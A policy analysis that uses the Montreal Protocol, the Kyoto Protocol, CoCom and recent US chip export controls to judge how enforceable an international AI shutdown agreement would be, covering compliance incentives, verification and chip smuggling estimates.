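Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to phase out a profitable group of chemicals worldwide, and they have mostly done so. The best known are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and insulating foam. CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, the gas that shields life on the ground from ultraviolet light. The damage reaches every country, so each government could have left the cuts to others, but every member of the United Nations joined. Ozone-depleting chlorine in the atmosphere fell by about 15% between 1994 and early 2021, according to *Factsheet for two papers* (2021) from NOAA, the US agency that monitors the oceans and atmosphere.

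### How the treaty made it pay to join

The treaty limits each member's production and consumption of CFCs, and defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports. If it had limited only production, members could have closed their factories and bought the same chemicals from a state outside the treaty, which would have gained the sales. Barrett argues that limiting consumption reduced this leakage and so encouraged states to join. A shutdown order could do the same by forbidding members to run the banned system at home or buy its services from abroad.

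Members also may not trade in CFCs, or in products containing them, such as refrigerators, with states outside the treaty. Barrett noted in 2008 that members had never had to impose this ban, because the threat was enough (his 1997 model of sanctions explains why). Negotiators had also planned to ban products made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFC solvents, but experts judged that this was not feasible. A trade ban in an AI agreement would have the same weakness, because a drug that a banned model helped to design looks like any other drug.

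The protocol gave developing countries extra time and funding. Rich countries had to stop producing and consuming CFCs by 1996, apart from a few exemptions, but developing countries, including China, India and Brazil, had until 2010. From 1990, a Multilateral Fund financed by rich countries covered developing countries' compliance costs. It had received $2.27 billion by July 2007, an average of less than $150 million a year. In *The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol's Non-Compliance Procedure*, Victor (1996) attributes the high membership among developing countries mainly to this money and the threat of trade sanctions.

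The chemical companies that made CFCs could recover some of the sales they lost under the Montreal Protocol. They were also the best placed to develop replacements, and the treaty created a market for these by phasing out CFCs.

Finally, members could make the treaty stricter without negotiating a new one. The 1987 text required rich countries only to freeze their use of CFCs and then reduce it. Members amended or adjusted the treaty seven times by 1998, adding new substances and turning the reductions into bans. An amendment binds only the governments that ratify it, but faster cuts to a substance already on the list bind every member automatically. Agreements that attract every country by requiring little usually stay weak, and the ability to tighten the treaty helped it avoid this.

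### The contrast with Kyoto

The Kyoto Protocol had the same free-rider problem as the Montreal Protocol but gave states much weaker incentives to cooperate. It limited the emissions a country produced, not the emissions from making its imports, so a factory could move to a state with no limit and keep its customers. Developing countries had no limits. The United States, which was supposed to cut its emissions to 7% below their 1990 level, refused to ratify, partly because it feared that industry would move to those countries. Its emissions in 2005 were 16% above the 1990 level.

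Canada ratified the Kyoto Protocol and promised a cut of 6%, but by 2005 its emissions had risen by 25%, and its government later gave up on the target. The penalty that violators were supposed to impose on themselves was not legally binding, because members had not adopted the necessary amendment. Members could also have barred a violator from trading emission permits, but that would have hurt some of the countries that had complied, since excluding a large seller would have raised the price of permits for buyers, and excluding a large buyer would have lowered it for sellers.

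Countries still willing to join could also demand concessions. After the United States refused to join the Kyoto Protocol, Canada and Japan insisted on generous credit for the carbon their forests absorbed as a condition of ratifying. Granting this credit gained the protocol members but reduced the cuts it required.

The comparison can't show how much of the difference was due to treaty design. Barrett points out that ozone loss harms every country, that the damage was large, mainly because of deaths from skin cancer, and that replacing the chemicals cost relatively little. A rich country might have gained from cutting its own CFCs even if nobody else had. It would then have been in the harmony game described earlier, and the treaty's main achievement would have been to bring in the countries that were not. Cutting carbon emissions meant changing how whole economies produced energy. A trade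 ban and a compensation fund would have strengthened Kyoto, but they would have had to overcome much greater costs.

### What the statistics add

Before the treaty, a country that made more CFCs could hope for a higher baseline, the level from which it would have to cut. Auffhammer, Morzuch and Stranlund (2003), in *Production of Chlorofluorocarbons in Anticipation of the Montreal Protocol*, found evidence that this raised world production. Because their data were limited, they treated the world as two players, the United States and everyone else, so their result offers little evidence about individual countries. A shutdown order that allotted computing power according to past use would give states a similar reason to build data centres while they negotiated.

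Each government's decision to join can also affect whether others do. Wagner (2016), in *Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation*, treats joining as a choice that governments face again in every period. Each new member makes joining more attractive to the rest if members mainly benefit one another, but gives them a reason to wait if outsiders benefit too. Wagner applies this model to the Montreal Protocol, among other treaties. The protocol had both effects, because outsiders enjoyed a healthier ozone layer but could lose their trade in CFCs.

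Later trade agreements offer some evidence on enforcement. Abman, Lundberg and Szmurlo (2022), in *Trade, Emissions and Environmental Spillovers*, compared countries' use of ozone-depleting substances in the three years before and after they signed 265 regional trade agreements. On average, countries were using about 1,400 tonnes less CFC a year (weighted by harm to ozone) than their targets allowed. That margin shrank by about 980 tonnes after they signed an agreement with no ozone clause, but grew after they signed one that required them to control these substances or obey the Montreal Protocol. Whether the clause was enforceable through the trade agreement's own dispute procedure made no clear difference for CFCs.

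This is weak evidence that trade pressure improves compliance. When Abman and colleagues measured from the date an agreement took effect instead of the date it was signed, the effect of the clauses on CFCs was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Countries that accepted such clauses may also have already been cutting faster. The wide margin fits Downs and colleagues' warning that a good compliance record may mean only that the targets were easy, although Abman and colleagues had to estimate the targets for years between the treaty's deadlines.

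### Russia misses its deadline

In 1990, Russian factories made 110,000 of the 125,000 tonnes of ozone-depleting substances produced in the Soviet Union. After the Soviet collapse, Russia remained the region's only producer and supplied at least 20 countries there. The Protocol required Russia to stop producing and consuming CFCs and several related chemicals by 1 January 1996. Until then Russia had kept within its limits, but it admitted that this was only because its economy had shrunk. In May 1995, Russia, Belarus, Bulgaria, Poland and Ukraine warned the other members that they could not meet the deadline, and Russia asked for up to five more years.

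Werksman (1996), in *Compliance and Transition*, describes how Russia defended itself. Russia argued that the Soviet Union, not Russia, had joined the treaty, although Russia itself had ratified the 1990 amendment. It called the Soviet collapse force majeure, an event beyond a state's control that excuses it from its obligations. It also pointed out that newer environmental treaties gave former communist countries more leeway. Russia never threatened to leave the treaty. If it had left, it could have kept making CFCs for its own use, but it would have lost the right to sell them to members, including the developing countries that could still legally buy them.

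The case went to the Implementation Committee, a group of ten member states that questions governments about their compliance and makes recommendations. The committee treated Russia's warning as a formal self-report of non-compliance. It then proposed trade restrictions and financial help, but could not get Russia to agree to the terms on trade and monitoring.

The full membership adopted most of the committee's plan in Vienna in December 1995. The decision gave Russia no formal extension but let it keep supplying the former Soviet republics that relied on it, provided they did not resell the chemicals. It left unclear whether Russia could still sell directly to developing countries. Several developing countries had pushed for a stricter ban, and Werksman notes that they were Russia's competitors in that market. As with the European Union's threatened tariffs, the states demanding punishment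 stood to gain from it. Russia objected and asked for a vote, but the meeting recorded the objection and declared a consensus anyway.

Russia did not qualify for the Multilateral Fund, to which it owed more than $54 million, so the money came from the Global Environment Facility, an international fund for environmental projects. The first grant, of $8.6 million, paid for replacing CFCs in aerosol sprays, which would cut Russia's CFC consumption by about a tenth of its 1992 level. Russian companies added $5.6 million. The facility split its support into three instalments and approved the second on condition that Russia answered the committee's questions satisfactorily. This made the threat of punishment more credible, because the donors could carry it out by withholding their own money. Werksman expected the grants to matter more to Russia than the vaguely worded trade limits.

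Russian factories stopped making CFCs at the end of 2000, after donor governments paid for the closures through the World Bank. Russia finished about five years late, which was roughly the extra time the other members had refused to grant it.

The outcome partly supports Chayes and Chayes, who preferred help to sanctions, but the help had conditions and the members were prepared to restrict trade. Victor describes a smaller case in which Mauritania failed to report its data, and a threat to cut off its funding produced almost immediate results. He also argues that the treaty's strictness made the committee weak, because countries that doubted they could meet the limits did not want a powerful body judging them.

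Russia's openness also had limits. Many observers privately doubted its data, which nobody could check independently. Werksman cites an estimate that illegal imports into the European Union from Russia and Estonia in 1994 equalled the amount the EU was allowed to manufacture that year. The committee dealt with a government that had admitted it would miss a deadline, so the case is weak evidence of how members would respond to a government that denied cheating.

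### The CFC-11 that nobody reported

Members had reported that production of CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam, ended by 2010. Old foam and cooling equipment still leaked it, but without new production, scientists expected its concentration in the air to fall faster and faster. By 2013 the decline had slowed, which suggested that someone was making the gas again.

Two monitoring networks measure CFC-11 in the air at 13 remote sites around the world. Scientists can calculate global emissions from the gas's concentration, how quickly that concentration changes, and the gas's atmospheric lifetime of about 52 years. The difference in concentration between the hemispheres indicated that the extra gas came from the north, but finding the source required closer stations. Instruments in South Korea and on a Japanese island recorded plumes of polluted air, which researchers traced to eastern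 China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei, using wind data.

Old foam could not easily explain the plumes, because the same region also emitted more carbon tetrachloride and CFC-12 than expected. Carbon tetrachloride is the raw material for CFC-11, and factories usually produce CFC-12 alongside CFC-11. Research cited in *CCl4 emissions in eastern China during 2021–2022* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) attributes at least 40% to 60% of the global increase to eastern China.

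The table gives NOAA's figures in gigagrams a year, where one gigagram is 1,000 tonnes.

| Period | Global CFC-11 emissions | Emissions from eastern China |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 56 ± 10 | 7.2 ± 1.5 |
| 2014–2017 (global figure to 2018) | 70 ± 10 | 15 ± 4 |
| 2019 | 52 ± 10 | 5 ± 1 |

Scientists published the global finding in 2018, about five years after emissions began to rise, and traced the plumes to the two provinces in 2019. China carried out inspections in late 2018 and 2019 and announced tougher enforcement. The inspectors found much less illegal production than the measurements implied. Even so, annual global emissions fell by 18 ± 6 gigagrams, or about a quarter, between 2018 and 2019.

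The timing suggests that exposure and inspections worked, but CFC-11 production may have begun to fall before either. Emissions of carbon tetrachloride and CFC-12 from eastern China declined a year or two before CFC-11 emissions did, which implies that production was already dropping in 2017 and 2018. Eastern China accounts for only 60 ± 30% of the global decline, and nobody has identified where the rest came from. Emissions in 2019 may still have been 2 to 24 gigagrams higher than they would have been without the renewed production.

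Although emissions fell, NOAA estimates that the unreported production added between 90 and 725 gigagrams to the CFC-11 stored in foam and equipment, which will leak out over many years. The episode also did not test the treaty's sanctions. Abman and colleagues report that no member had been suspended from its treaty rights by 2022. The measurements show that outsiders could detect a large violation without the help of the country where it took place, and that emissions fell around the time its government acted. They cannot show whether any Chinese official knew about the production.

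### Gaps that remain

Later discrepancies are harder to interpret, partly because the monitoring has large gaps. HCFC-141b, a weaker ozone-depleting gas that replaced CFC-11 in many foams, is itself being phased out. *A renewed rise in global HCFC-141b emissions between 2017–2021* (Western, Redington and colleagues, 2022) found that emissions increased even though reported production fell. The increase might have come from discarded refrigerators, which would be legal, or from unreported production. The regions with good enough measurements accounted for only about 30% of global emissions in 2020, and their combined emissions appeared to have fallen, so Western and colleagues could not tell where the increase came from.

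The treaty's exemptions also mean that even a precise measurement of emissions may not prove a violation. Li and colleagues estimated that eastern China emitted 7.6 ± 1.7 gigagrams of carbon tetrachloride a year in 2021 and 2022. For 2021, China had reported only 0.12 gigagrams of consumption for uses that release the chemical into the air. But the treaty does not restrict using carbon tetrachloride as an ingredient in other chemicals or producing it accidentally as a by-product. When the researchers sampled exhaust from 17 industries, they found some of the highest concentrations at machinery factories, which the government had not identified as a source in its supervision of the chemical.

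Making the replacements for CFCs can itself release CFCs. Factories can use CFC-113 and CFC-114 to make HFC-134a, a common refrigerant, and may release CFC-115 while making another. Bourguet and Lickley (2024), in *Bayesian modeling of HFC production pipeline suggests growth in unreported CFC by-product*, attribute 90% of CFC-113 emissions from 2015 to 2019 to HFC-134a production. They suspect that factories in developing countries are making large and growing amounts of CFC-113 and CFC-114 without reporting them, though leakier equipment could also explain some of the emissions. Governments must report CFCs made as ingredients, but not by-products or chemicals that a plant makes and uses up within one integrated process. A shutdown order that did not cover developers' internal use of a banned model would have a similar gap.

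Licensing and reporting under the treaty also have gaps. The Environmental Investigation Agency describes them in its *EIA Briefing to the Informal Meeting on Facilitating Implementation* (2025). The agency campaigns for stricter controls, but it takes many of its figures from the treaty's secretariat. In a review of 100 national licensing systems, only 70 explicitly required a licence for exports, as the treaty requires, and only about a quarter controlled goods in transit. In 2023, 17.7% of members missed the deadline for reporting their annual data, the highest share in ten years. Each year since 2019, at least 79 members have failed to report where their imports came from. The agency also notes that nobody independently checks whether a country's licensing system meets the treaty's requirements.

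These failures have not undone the treaty, but they suggest that cheating would be much easier if outsiders could not sample the air. An AI agreement could not rely on an equivalent check.

### How far does the comparison with AI hold?

The first condition behind the treaty's success was that governments could replace CFCs at modest cost. Consumers kept their refrigerators, and chemical companies sold the new coolants. Something similar might be possible if a shutdown order targeted one flawed AI model and safer models, perhaps sold by the same developer, could do the same work. But if a system is dangerous because it is so capable, an equally capable substitute may be just as dangerous. States would then have to give up what the system did for them, which is closer to the problem with the Kyoto Protocol.

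Cheating on the ozone treaty also brings fairly small rewards. The Environmental Investigation Agency calculates that smugglers can make more than €20,000 a tonne selling illegal HFCs, the refrigerants that replaced CFCs, in the European Union. The European industry estimated in 2022 that this trade caused lost profits of up to €640 million a year. But no government expects illegal refrigerant to change the balance of power, so the Chinese government could act against foam and chemical producers without giving up anything important to its security. A government that hoped to gain a decisive military lead from a secret AI system might itself break a shutdown agreement, and inspectors who answered to it would then be useless.

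Larger rewards for defecting also make cooperation more expensive to buy. Rich countries could persuade developing countries to give up CFCs for less than $150 million a year. A fund that compensated states for losing AI systems their companies and armies depended on would probably need far more, and it might have nothing to offer that a frightened government valued as much as those systems.

A third difference is that damage to the ozone layer builds up slowly. If nobody repeats the CFC-11 violation, the gas it released will probably add less than 2.5% to the chlorine that long-lived gases put into the atmosphere. Members could take five years to discover the violation and still avoid a substantial delay to the ozone layer's recovery. That slowness also let them give developing countries an extra 14 years to give up CFCs and wait five years for Russia. In Gan's model of an AI pause, by contrast,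 monitors that needed five years on average to discover a secret programme would have only an 18% chance of finding it within the initial 12-month response window, when deterring it would take a 32% chance. A long grace period for some states would be just as dangerous if they could use it to catch up.

Small violations are also more tolerable when damage builds up gradually. Each tonne of CFC-11 adds a little harm, so a treaty that stops 95% of production prevents most of the damage. The same would not be true of an AI system that could cause a catastrophe from a single running copy.

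The most important property of CFC-11 for verification is that it can be detected from abroad. It escapes from factories and foam, crosses borders and stays in the air for decades, so scientists in South Korea could detect Chinese production without entering China. This avoids the conflict that Coe and Vaynman describe in arms control, because an air sample reveals a banned chemical but no military secrets. By contrast, stored model weights emit nothing, and a data centre's heat does not reveal which model it is running.

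A state that defected for commercial gain would be easier to catch than one that kept the system for its own intelligence agencies or weapons laboratories. To profit from the customers that other states had given up, it would have to offer them the system, which foreign governments could then test. The ozone record therefore offers more hope of stopping a trade in banned AI services than of stopping a secret military programme.

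## Evidence from export controls

When a government restricts exports of a technology, its companies lose sales, and suppliers in other countries can take them if their governments don't impose the same restrictions. Western governments faced this problem when they tried to keep military technology from the Soviet Union. The United States and its allies have faced it again since 2022 over advanced chips and the machines that make them. Both cases provide evidence on whether states will maintain a costly restraint when a rival supplier can profit from it.

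Neither case tests a shutdown. The suppliers kept using the technology and gave up only some foreign customers, a much smaller sacrifice than switching off their own AI. The target also never agreed to the restraint and had a strong incentive to get around it. The cases are therefore mostly evidence about leakage and about whether allies with different interests can enforce a common rule.

### CoCom

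The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, known as CoCom, included the United States, Japan and most of NATO. From 1950 to 1994 its members met in Paris to agree on goods that none of them would sell to communist countries. CoCom had little authority, according to Wrubel's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (1989). It rested on no treaty, employed about a dozen people and could not penalise a member that ignored its decisions. Members had to agree unanimously to ban a product or allow an exception, but each government enforced the bans itself and chose which sales to submit for approval.

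Western Europe and Japan readily agreed to export controls at first because they were recovering from the war and depended on American money, as Bown points out in *The Return of Export Controls* (2023). A 1951 American law denied aid to any country that let strategic goods reach the communist bloc. By the 1980s the allies no longer needed the aid, and their companies could compete with American ones. Washington wanted to ban more products, but the allies wanted to ban fewer and suspected the Americans of defining products so that the bans hurt European and Japanese companies but not their American competitors.

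Wrubel describes how an American company lost a sale by following export rules that French companies had ignored. In 1976 the toolmaker Cyril Bath applied to sell ten metal-forming presses to the Soviet Union. The US government refused, then changed its mind because the Soviets could buy similar presses from France, and asked CoCom for an exception. French companies had exported the presses without seeking CoCom's approval, but France had never admitted this, so CoCom turned the American request down. The Soviet Union got its presses from France.

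### Toshiba and Kongsberg

In 1981 Toshiba Machine, a Japanese subsidiary of Toshiba, agreed to sell the Soviet Union four computer-controlled milling machines that could make quieter submarine propellers. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned company, supplied the controllers. Both companies made false declarations to get export licences. The four machines cost $17.4 million, and Toshiba Machine sold four smaller ones for $10.7 million in 1983, according to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014). Estimates of the damage to the US Navy run from $1 billion to $100 billion. Even the lowest estimate is about 35 times what Toshiba Machine charged for all eight machines, and the United States bore that cost.

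Toshiba had turned down earlier Soviet requests, but it reconsidered after learning that French firms were selling the Soviets similar equipment (Lind and Mastanduno 2025, *Hard Then, Harder Now*). Toshiba might have followed the rules if its competitors had, but it saw no point in doing so alone. Bown writes that since the early 1970s Kongsberg had been working with toolmakers in France, West Germany, Italy and Britain on potentially dangerous sales, and that official inquiries found still more violations.

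The sale became public only in 1987. By one account, an employee of a trading firm involved in the deal had reported it to CoCom after trying to blackmail his colleagues. By another, American officials noticed that Soviet submarines had become quieter and inferred the sale from this and other clues.

Japan then barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, which may have cost it more than $100 million in sales. Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company and charged its manager. The Japanese courts fined Toshiba only $15,000. Assuming the company valued all its exports equally, the prospect of losing $100 million would have deterred it from making $28 million of illegal sales only if it thought the chance of getting caught was at least 28%. It had little reason to think the risk was that high, because its French competitors seemed to be going unpunished.

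The US Congress responded in 1988 with a law that allowed the government to ban imports from foreign companies that broke CoCom's rules, stop buying from them, and sue them for the cost of restoring American military preparedness. Bown sees a risk that harsher penalties for selling a banned product will make allies less willing to ban it, and Fearon's argument about bargaining over strictly enforced agreements implies something similar. CoCom disbanded in 1994, before anyone could see whether the new penalties would strengthen it or shorten its list of banned products.

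### When the allies complied

Lind and Mastanduno find that CoCom worked reasonably well in the 1960s, when the United States accepted a narrow embargo on goods of clear military importance. Discipline declined in the 1970s, as relations with the Soviet Union improved and members, including the United States, asked for thousands of exceptions a year. The Nixon administration let an American company sell precision grinding machines that probably helped the Soviets improve their missile guidance, and as Washington asked for more exceptions, other members did too. France later defended its sales of milling machines partly by arguing that CoCom "did not work very well".

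American pressure could also make allies less cooperative. After Poland declared martial law in 1981, Washington extended its sanctions to European companies supplying a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told the companies to ignore the sanctions and honour their contracts. These governments had agreed to restrict military technology, but they did not accept that Washington could use the controls to punish the Soviet Union for its conduct in Poland.

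It is hard to say how much CoCom slowed the Soviet military. In 1978 the official who directed the Pentagon's export controls said that restrictions on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. The Pentagon later calculated that the lead in microelectronics had been 10 to 12 years in the mid-1970s and that Soviet acquisitions had cut it to between four and six by the mid-1980s. The two estimates are hard to reconcile, and both come from a department that wanted stricter controls. Lind and Mastanduno think the Soviet economy's failings mattered most. Soviet factories obtained much Western equipment but had trouble copying it and spreading its use.

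### Bringing in Japan and the Netherlands

CoCom's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, includes Russia, targets no particular country and lets each member decide what to export. It was therefore of little use to the United States in restricting China's access to advanced computing. On 7 October 2022 the United States banned exports to China of the most powerful AI chips and of equipment for making advanced chips. It acted alone, although Japanese and Dutch companies made some of the most important equipment. Bown warned in January 2023 that these foreign companies could take over the business that American companies had given up, in which case the controls would hurt the American companies without protecting national security.

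Suppose two countries each sell equipment worth 4 a year to the same rival, and each would gain 5 in security if the rival could get none. If one country stops selling, the other picks up half of its sales. The country that keeps selling then gets D = 6 and the one that stops gets E = 0, compared with H = 5 if both stop and N = 4 if neither does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, even though both countries would rather the rival got no equipment.

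The three governments reached an understanding later that January. Japan began to require export licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment in July 2023. In September the Netherlands did the same for the more advanced of ASML's deep ultraviolet machines. It had already kept ASML from selling China its extreme ultraviolet machines, which are more advanced still.

The allies joined partly because they shared Washington's fears and partly because of American pressure. A former Biden administration official told Lind and Mastanduno that the Netherlands had agreed only "under significant duress". The implicit threat was that Washington would use its rules on foreign-made goods, mainly the foreign direct product rule, which lets it control products made abroad with American technology. Almost every chip depends on American tools or design software, so few suppliers are beyond the rule's reach.

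In the example, blocking more than a sixth of the other country's sales would bring D below 5, making joining that country's better choice as long as the first country keeps its own restrictions. When the United States extended its rules again in December 2024, it initially exempted Japanese and Dutch suppliers because their governments had promised similar controls. A government could therefore run its own licensing system if it joined, and might lose the sales anyway if it refused.

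The allies' controls came nine to eleven months after the American ones, whereas CoCom decisions had applied to every member at once. Chinese companies used the delay to stockpile chips, chemicals and deep ultraviolet machines, and ASML and other foreign toolmakers gained the sales. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, used such machines to make advanced chips for Huawei. When Washington criticised ASML for filling Chinese orders, the Dutch government said it would not get involved.

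The allies' rules still differed in 2025. The United States publishes a list of Chinese companies that need a licence to buy American technology. Japan avoids mentioning China in its rules, and European governments resist singling out a country. Japan resisted American requests to restrict sales of chemicals, one of its major exports. American officials also pressed Japan and the Netherlands to stop their companies from servicing machines already in Chinese factories, which in ASML's case would have meant breaking contracts. None of the United States' allies has anything like its foreign direct product rule, so their control over a product weakens once it reaches a buyer in another country.

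South Korea passed no controls of its own, but its companies reduced their chip exports to comply with American law. Washington gave Samsung, SK Hynix and Taiwan's TSMC waivers to keep supplying their factories in China with restricted technology below the most advanced level. Lind and Mastanduno interpret this as Washington putting the coalition's unity ahead of the embargo's strength. The waivers protected the companies' investments and kept advanced equipment flowing into China.

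### Reversals in Washington

The American rules still let Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, profit from sales to China. The first version set performance limits, and Nvidia designed the A800 and H800 to stay within them. Chinese companies ordered more than $5 billion worth of Nvidia chips for 2023 and 2024. When the government tightened the limits in October 2023, Nvidia designed another chip for China, the H20. China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before new restrictions in April 2025, according to *Diversion and resale* (2026) by the research group Epoch AI. These legal sales gave an American company a strong interest in keeping the controls loose.

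In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence for the H20. By August it had reversed the policy, reportedly in exchange for China relaxing its own controls on critical minerals. China then restricted imports of the H20. In December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200, which the US government had banned on security grounds, to approved Chinese customers if the government received a quarter of the revenue.

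These reversals make it harder to ask allies to give up sales. A Dutch official who had accepted lost sales for the sake of security could see Washington trade away the same kind of restriction for minerals. Lind and Mastanduno argue that controls become less effective at limiting a rival's military power once a government starts trading them away in negotiations. Throttling China to win an agreement on slower AI development depends on that kind of trade.

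On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department tightened the rules again. Companies in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil now need American licences for the most advanced chips. Data centres anywhere also need a licence to provide large amounts of computing power from such chips to China-based companies, as ChinaTechNews' *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026) reports. Previously, Chinese companies could rent banned chips abroad, generally legally, and the data centres that served them earned the money that Nvidia could not make by selling in China.

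Officials said the rule closed a loophole, but it may have had other purposes. *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters article in The Straits Times, described the department as scrambling to look tough after reports that it had ignored smuggling, and noted that Trump often threatens China over technology before such meetings. *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026), a ChinaTechNews article citing CNN, reported that the administration was also divided over how to regulate foreign sales of Nvidia's chips.

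China called the rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" (quoted in Deccan Chronicle, *China Condemns US Chip Curbs on Five Nations Ahead of Trump Visit*, 2026). It promised countermeasures as a deadline for a minerals deal approached (Stan, *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs*, 2026). The Shenzhen meeting produced no breakthrough on chips or rare earths, according to BigGo Finance.

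### How many chips got through?

Three groups have estimated how many chips reached China illegally. They measure computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could do the same number of operations a second. This measure ignores memory and software, which ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes as critical to a chip's performance.

Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. First, it added up the chips that indictments and press investigations claimed had gone missing or been diverted, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Adjusting for false allegations and undiscovered cases raised this to a median of about 530,000. Second, it multiplied the number of sellers that journalists had found in China by the amount each might sell, then added an allowance for chips that bypassed this market, which gave about 700,000. Combining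 the two estimates produced a median of 660,000, with a 90% chance that the true figure lies between 290,000 and 1.6 million.

The table shows Epoch AI's comparison of its own estimates with those from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a US think tank, and Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at ChinaTalk. The figures are medians in H100-equivalents, with 90% ranges in brackets.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
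|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | – | – |
| Zakaria | Uses the CNAS estimate | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

These similar estimates support each other less than independent ones would, because Zakaria started from the CNAS estimate and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS method. Customs records provide better independent evidence. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling, though countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons.

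The greatest uncertainty is how much smuggling investigators miss. Epoch AI's median assumption is that investigators have found about a quarter of diverted computing power, but it considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible. It based this partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. In the standard example, deterrence required a 32% chance of catching a violation in time to respond. A 25% chance of catching it eventually would be too low, especially since the chips may have been running for a year or more by then.

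Two cases make up about 90% of the alleged total. In one, US prosecutors charged several employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers containing Nvidia chips. In the indictment, they state that $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025 and imply that much more did. The other case involves Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company that US authorities began investigating in 2024. Journalists found that it had imported about 50,000 more chips than Nvidia counted at its sites. The discrepancy doesn't prove that the missing chips went to China, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none did. In a smaller case, a company called Hao Global made a plea deal covering 1,776 H100-equivalents believed to have reached China.

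Resellers had a lot to gain, because smuggled chips could sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. Selling them is legal in China, so the United States depends on other countries to stop them on the way. Several of these countries have no quarrel with China and earn money from the data centres that import the chips. A small state in a shutdown agreement would be in a similar position if it had to bear the cost of inspections and received only a small share of the benefit.

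### Did the controls slow China down?

By Epoch AI's median estimate, smuggled chips made up about a third of China's computing power at the end of 2025 and about 3% of the world's. These figures imply that China had roughly 9% of the world total, not counting what its companies rented abroad, and would have had about 6% without the smuggled chips. Smuggling therefore increased China's computing power by around half but left it far behind. An earlier estimate, from CNAS (2025), put smuggled chips at 1% to 30% of the computing power that China acquired in 2024 for running AI models.

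The smuggled stock also loses importance quickly as new chips arrive. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of a single family of AI chips in the third quarter of 2026, about three times the median estimate of everything smuggled through 2025. But by Epoch AI's median estimates, smuggling tripled between 2024 and 2025, while the computing power of all AI chips sold grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year.

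Supporters of the controls point to the weakness of Chinese production. An analysis from the Hudson Institute, a US think tank, puts Nvidia's leading chips at five to eight times the power of Huawei's best. It cites IFP's estimate that Huawei will produce computing power equivalent to 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, about 1% to 2% of the 6.89 million for the United States. The comparison leaves out other Chinese chipmakers and everything China imports, so it measures how far China is from replacing foreign chips, not how much computing power it has.

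Lind and Mastanduno emphasise how well Chinese companies have adapted. In 2023 Huawei released a phone with an advanced chip that SMIC made without access to the best machines. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that experts compared with leading American ones, although it used fewer and weaker chips. Huawei is building a research centre for chipmaking equipment, and the Chinese government has directed a $50 billion investment fund towards replacing foreign machines and design software. Lind and Mastanduno suggest that scarcity may be making Chinese companies more innovative, so controls could speed up China's progress in the long run.

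The evidence for this is suggestive at best. China set up its chip investment fund in 2014, long before the October 2022 rules, so some of the investment would have happened anyway. Lind and Mastanduno also cite research in which restricted firms later filed more patents, but its title refers to American anti-dumping measures, which penalise cheap imports from China and don't deprive Chinese companies of technology. Adaptation is also expensive. One expert they quote estimated that a Chinese company might need 3,000 or more H800s to do the work of 1,000 H100s.

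Both sides could be right about different periods. Controls can keep a country short of chips for several years while guaranteeing its companies a market for domestic replacements. Lind and Mastanduno themselves say that such pressure works best in the short term, before the target has adjusted. Controls also affect China's AI models less than its chip supply. Amodei estimates that Chinese models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months behind American ones. That is a modest gap for a country with about 9% of the world's computing power. Better algorithms, rented chips and copying from American models may all have helped to narrow it.

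A coalition that withholds chips can therefore delay other states' AI development, but the length of the delay is uncertain and probably shrinks over time. This matters for a shutdown order because the participating states would need to keep chips from those that refused to join. The restriction might work for many years against small states with no chip industry, but China is already building an alternative supply.

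### China's draft controls

China has begun to restrict its own AI exports. On 16 October 2026 it proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Companies would need permission to deploy restricted models abroad. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or research papers, and it does not cover foreigners who use a Chinese model through a website, app or programming interface. China's commerce ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one purpose of the controls was to prevent misuse. Until the final list takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

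If China adopts the draft, its government will have better records of which companies send powerful models abroad and a legal way to stop them. It could use both to carry out a shutdown order. But the draft exempts online access, which is the easiest route for leakage. If other states switched off their systems, a Chinese company could serve their customers from data centres at home without exporting anything the draft restricts.

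The draft also gives China something to withhold in negotiations with Washington, as it has withheld minerals. A restriction that a government can relax in return for a trade concession is weak evidence that the government would keep it once it became expensive.

### What held the suppliers together

The chip coalition has held partly because it needs so few members. A handful of companies in the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea control the hardest steps in making advanced chips, and all of these countries except the United States depend on American military support. If dozens of countries could build chipmaking machines, Washington would have had to persuade or threaten each of them.

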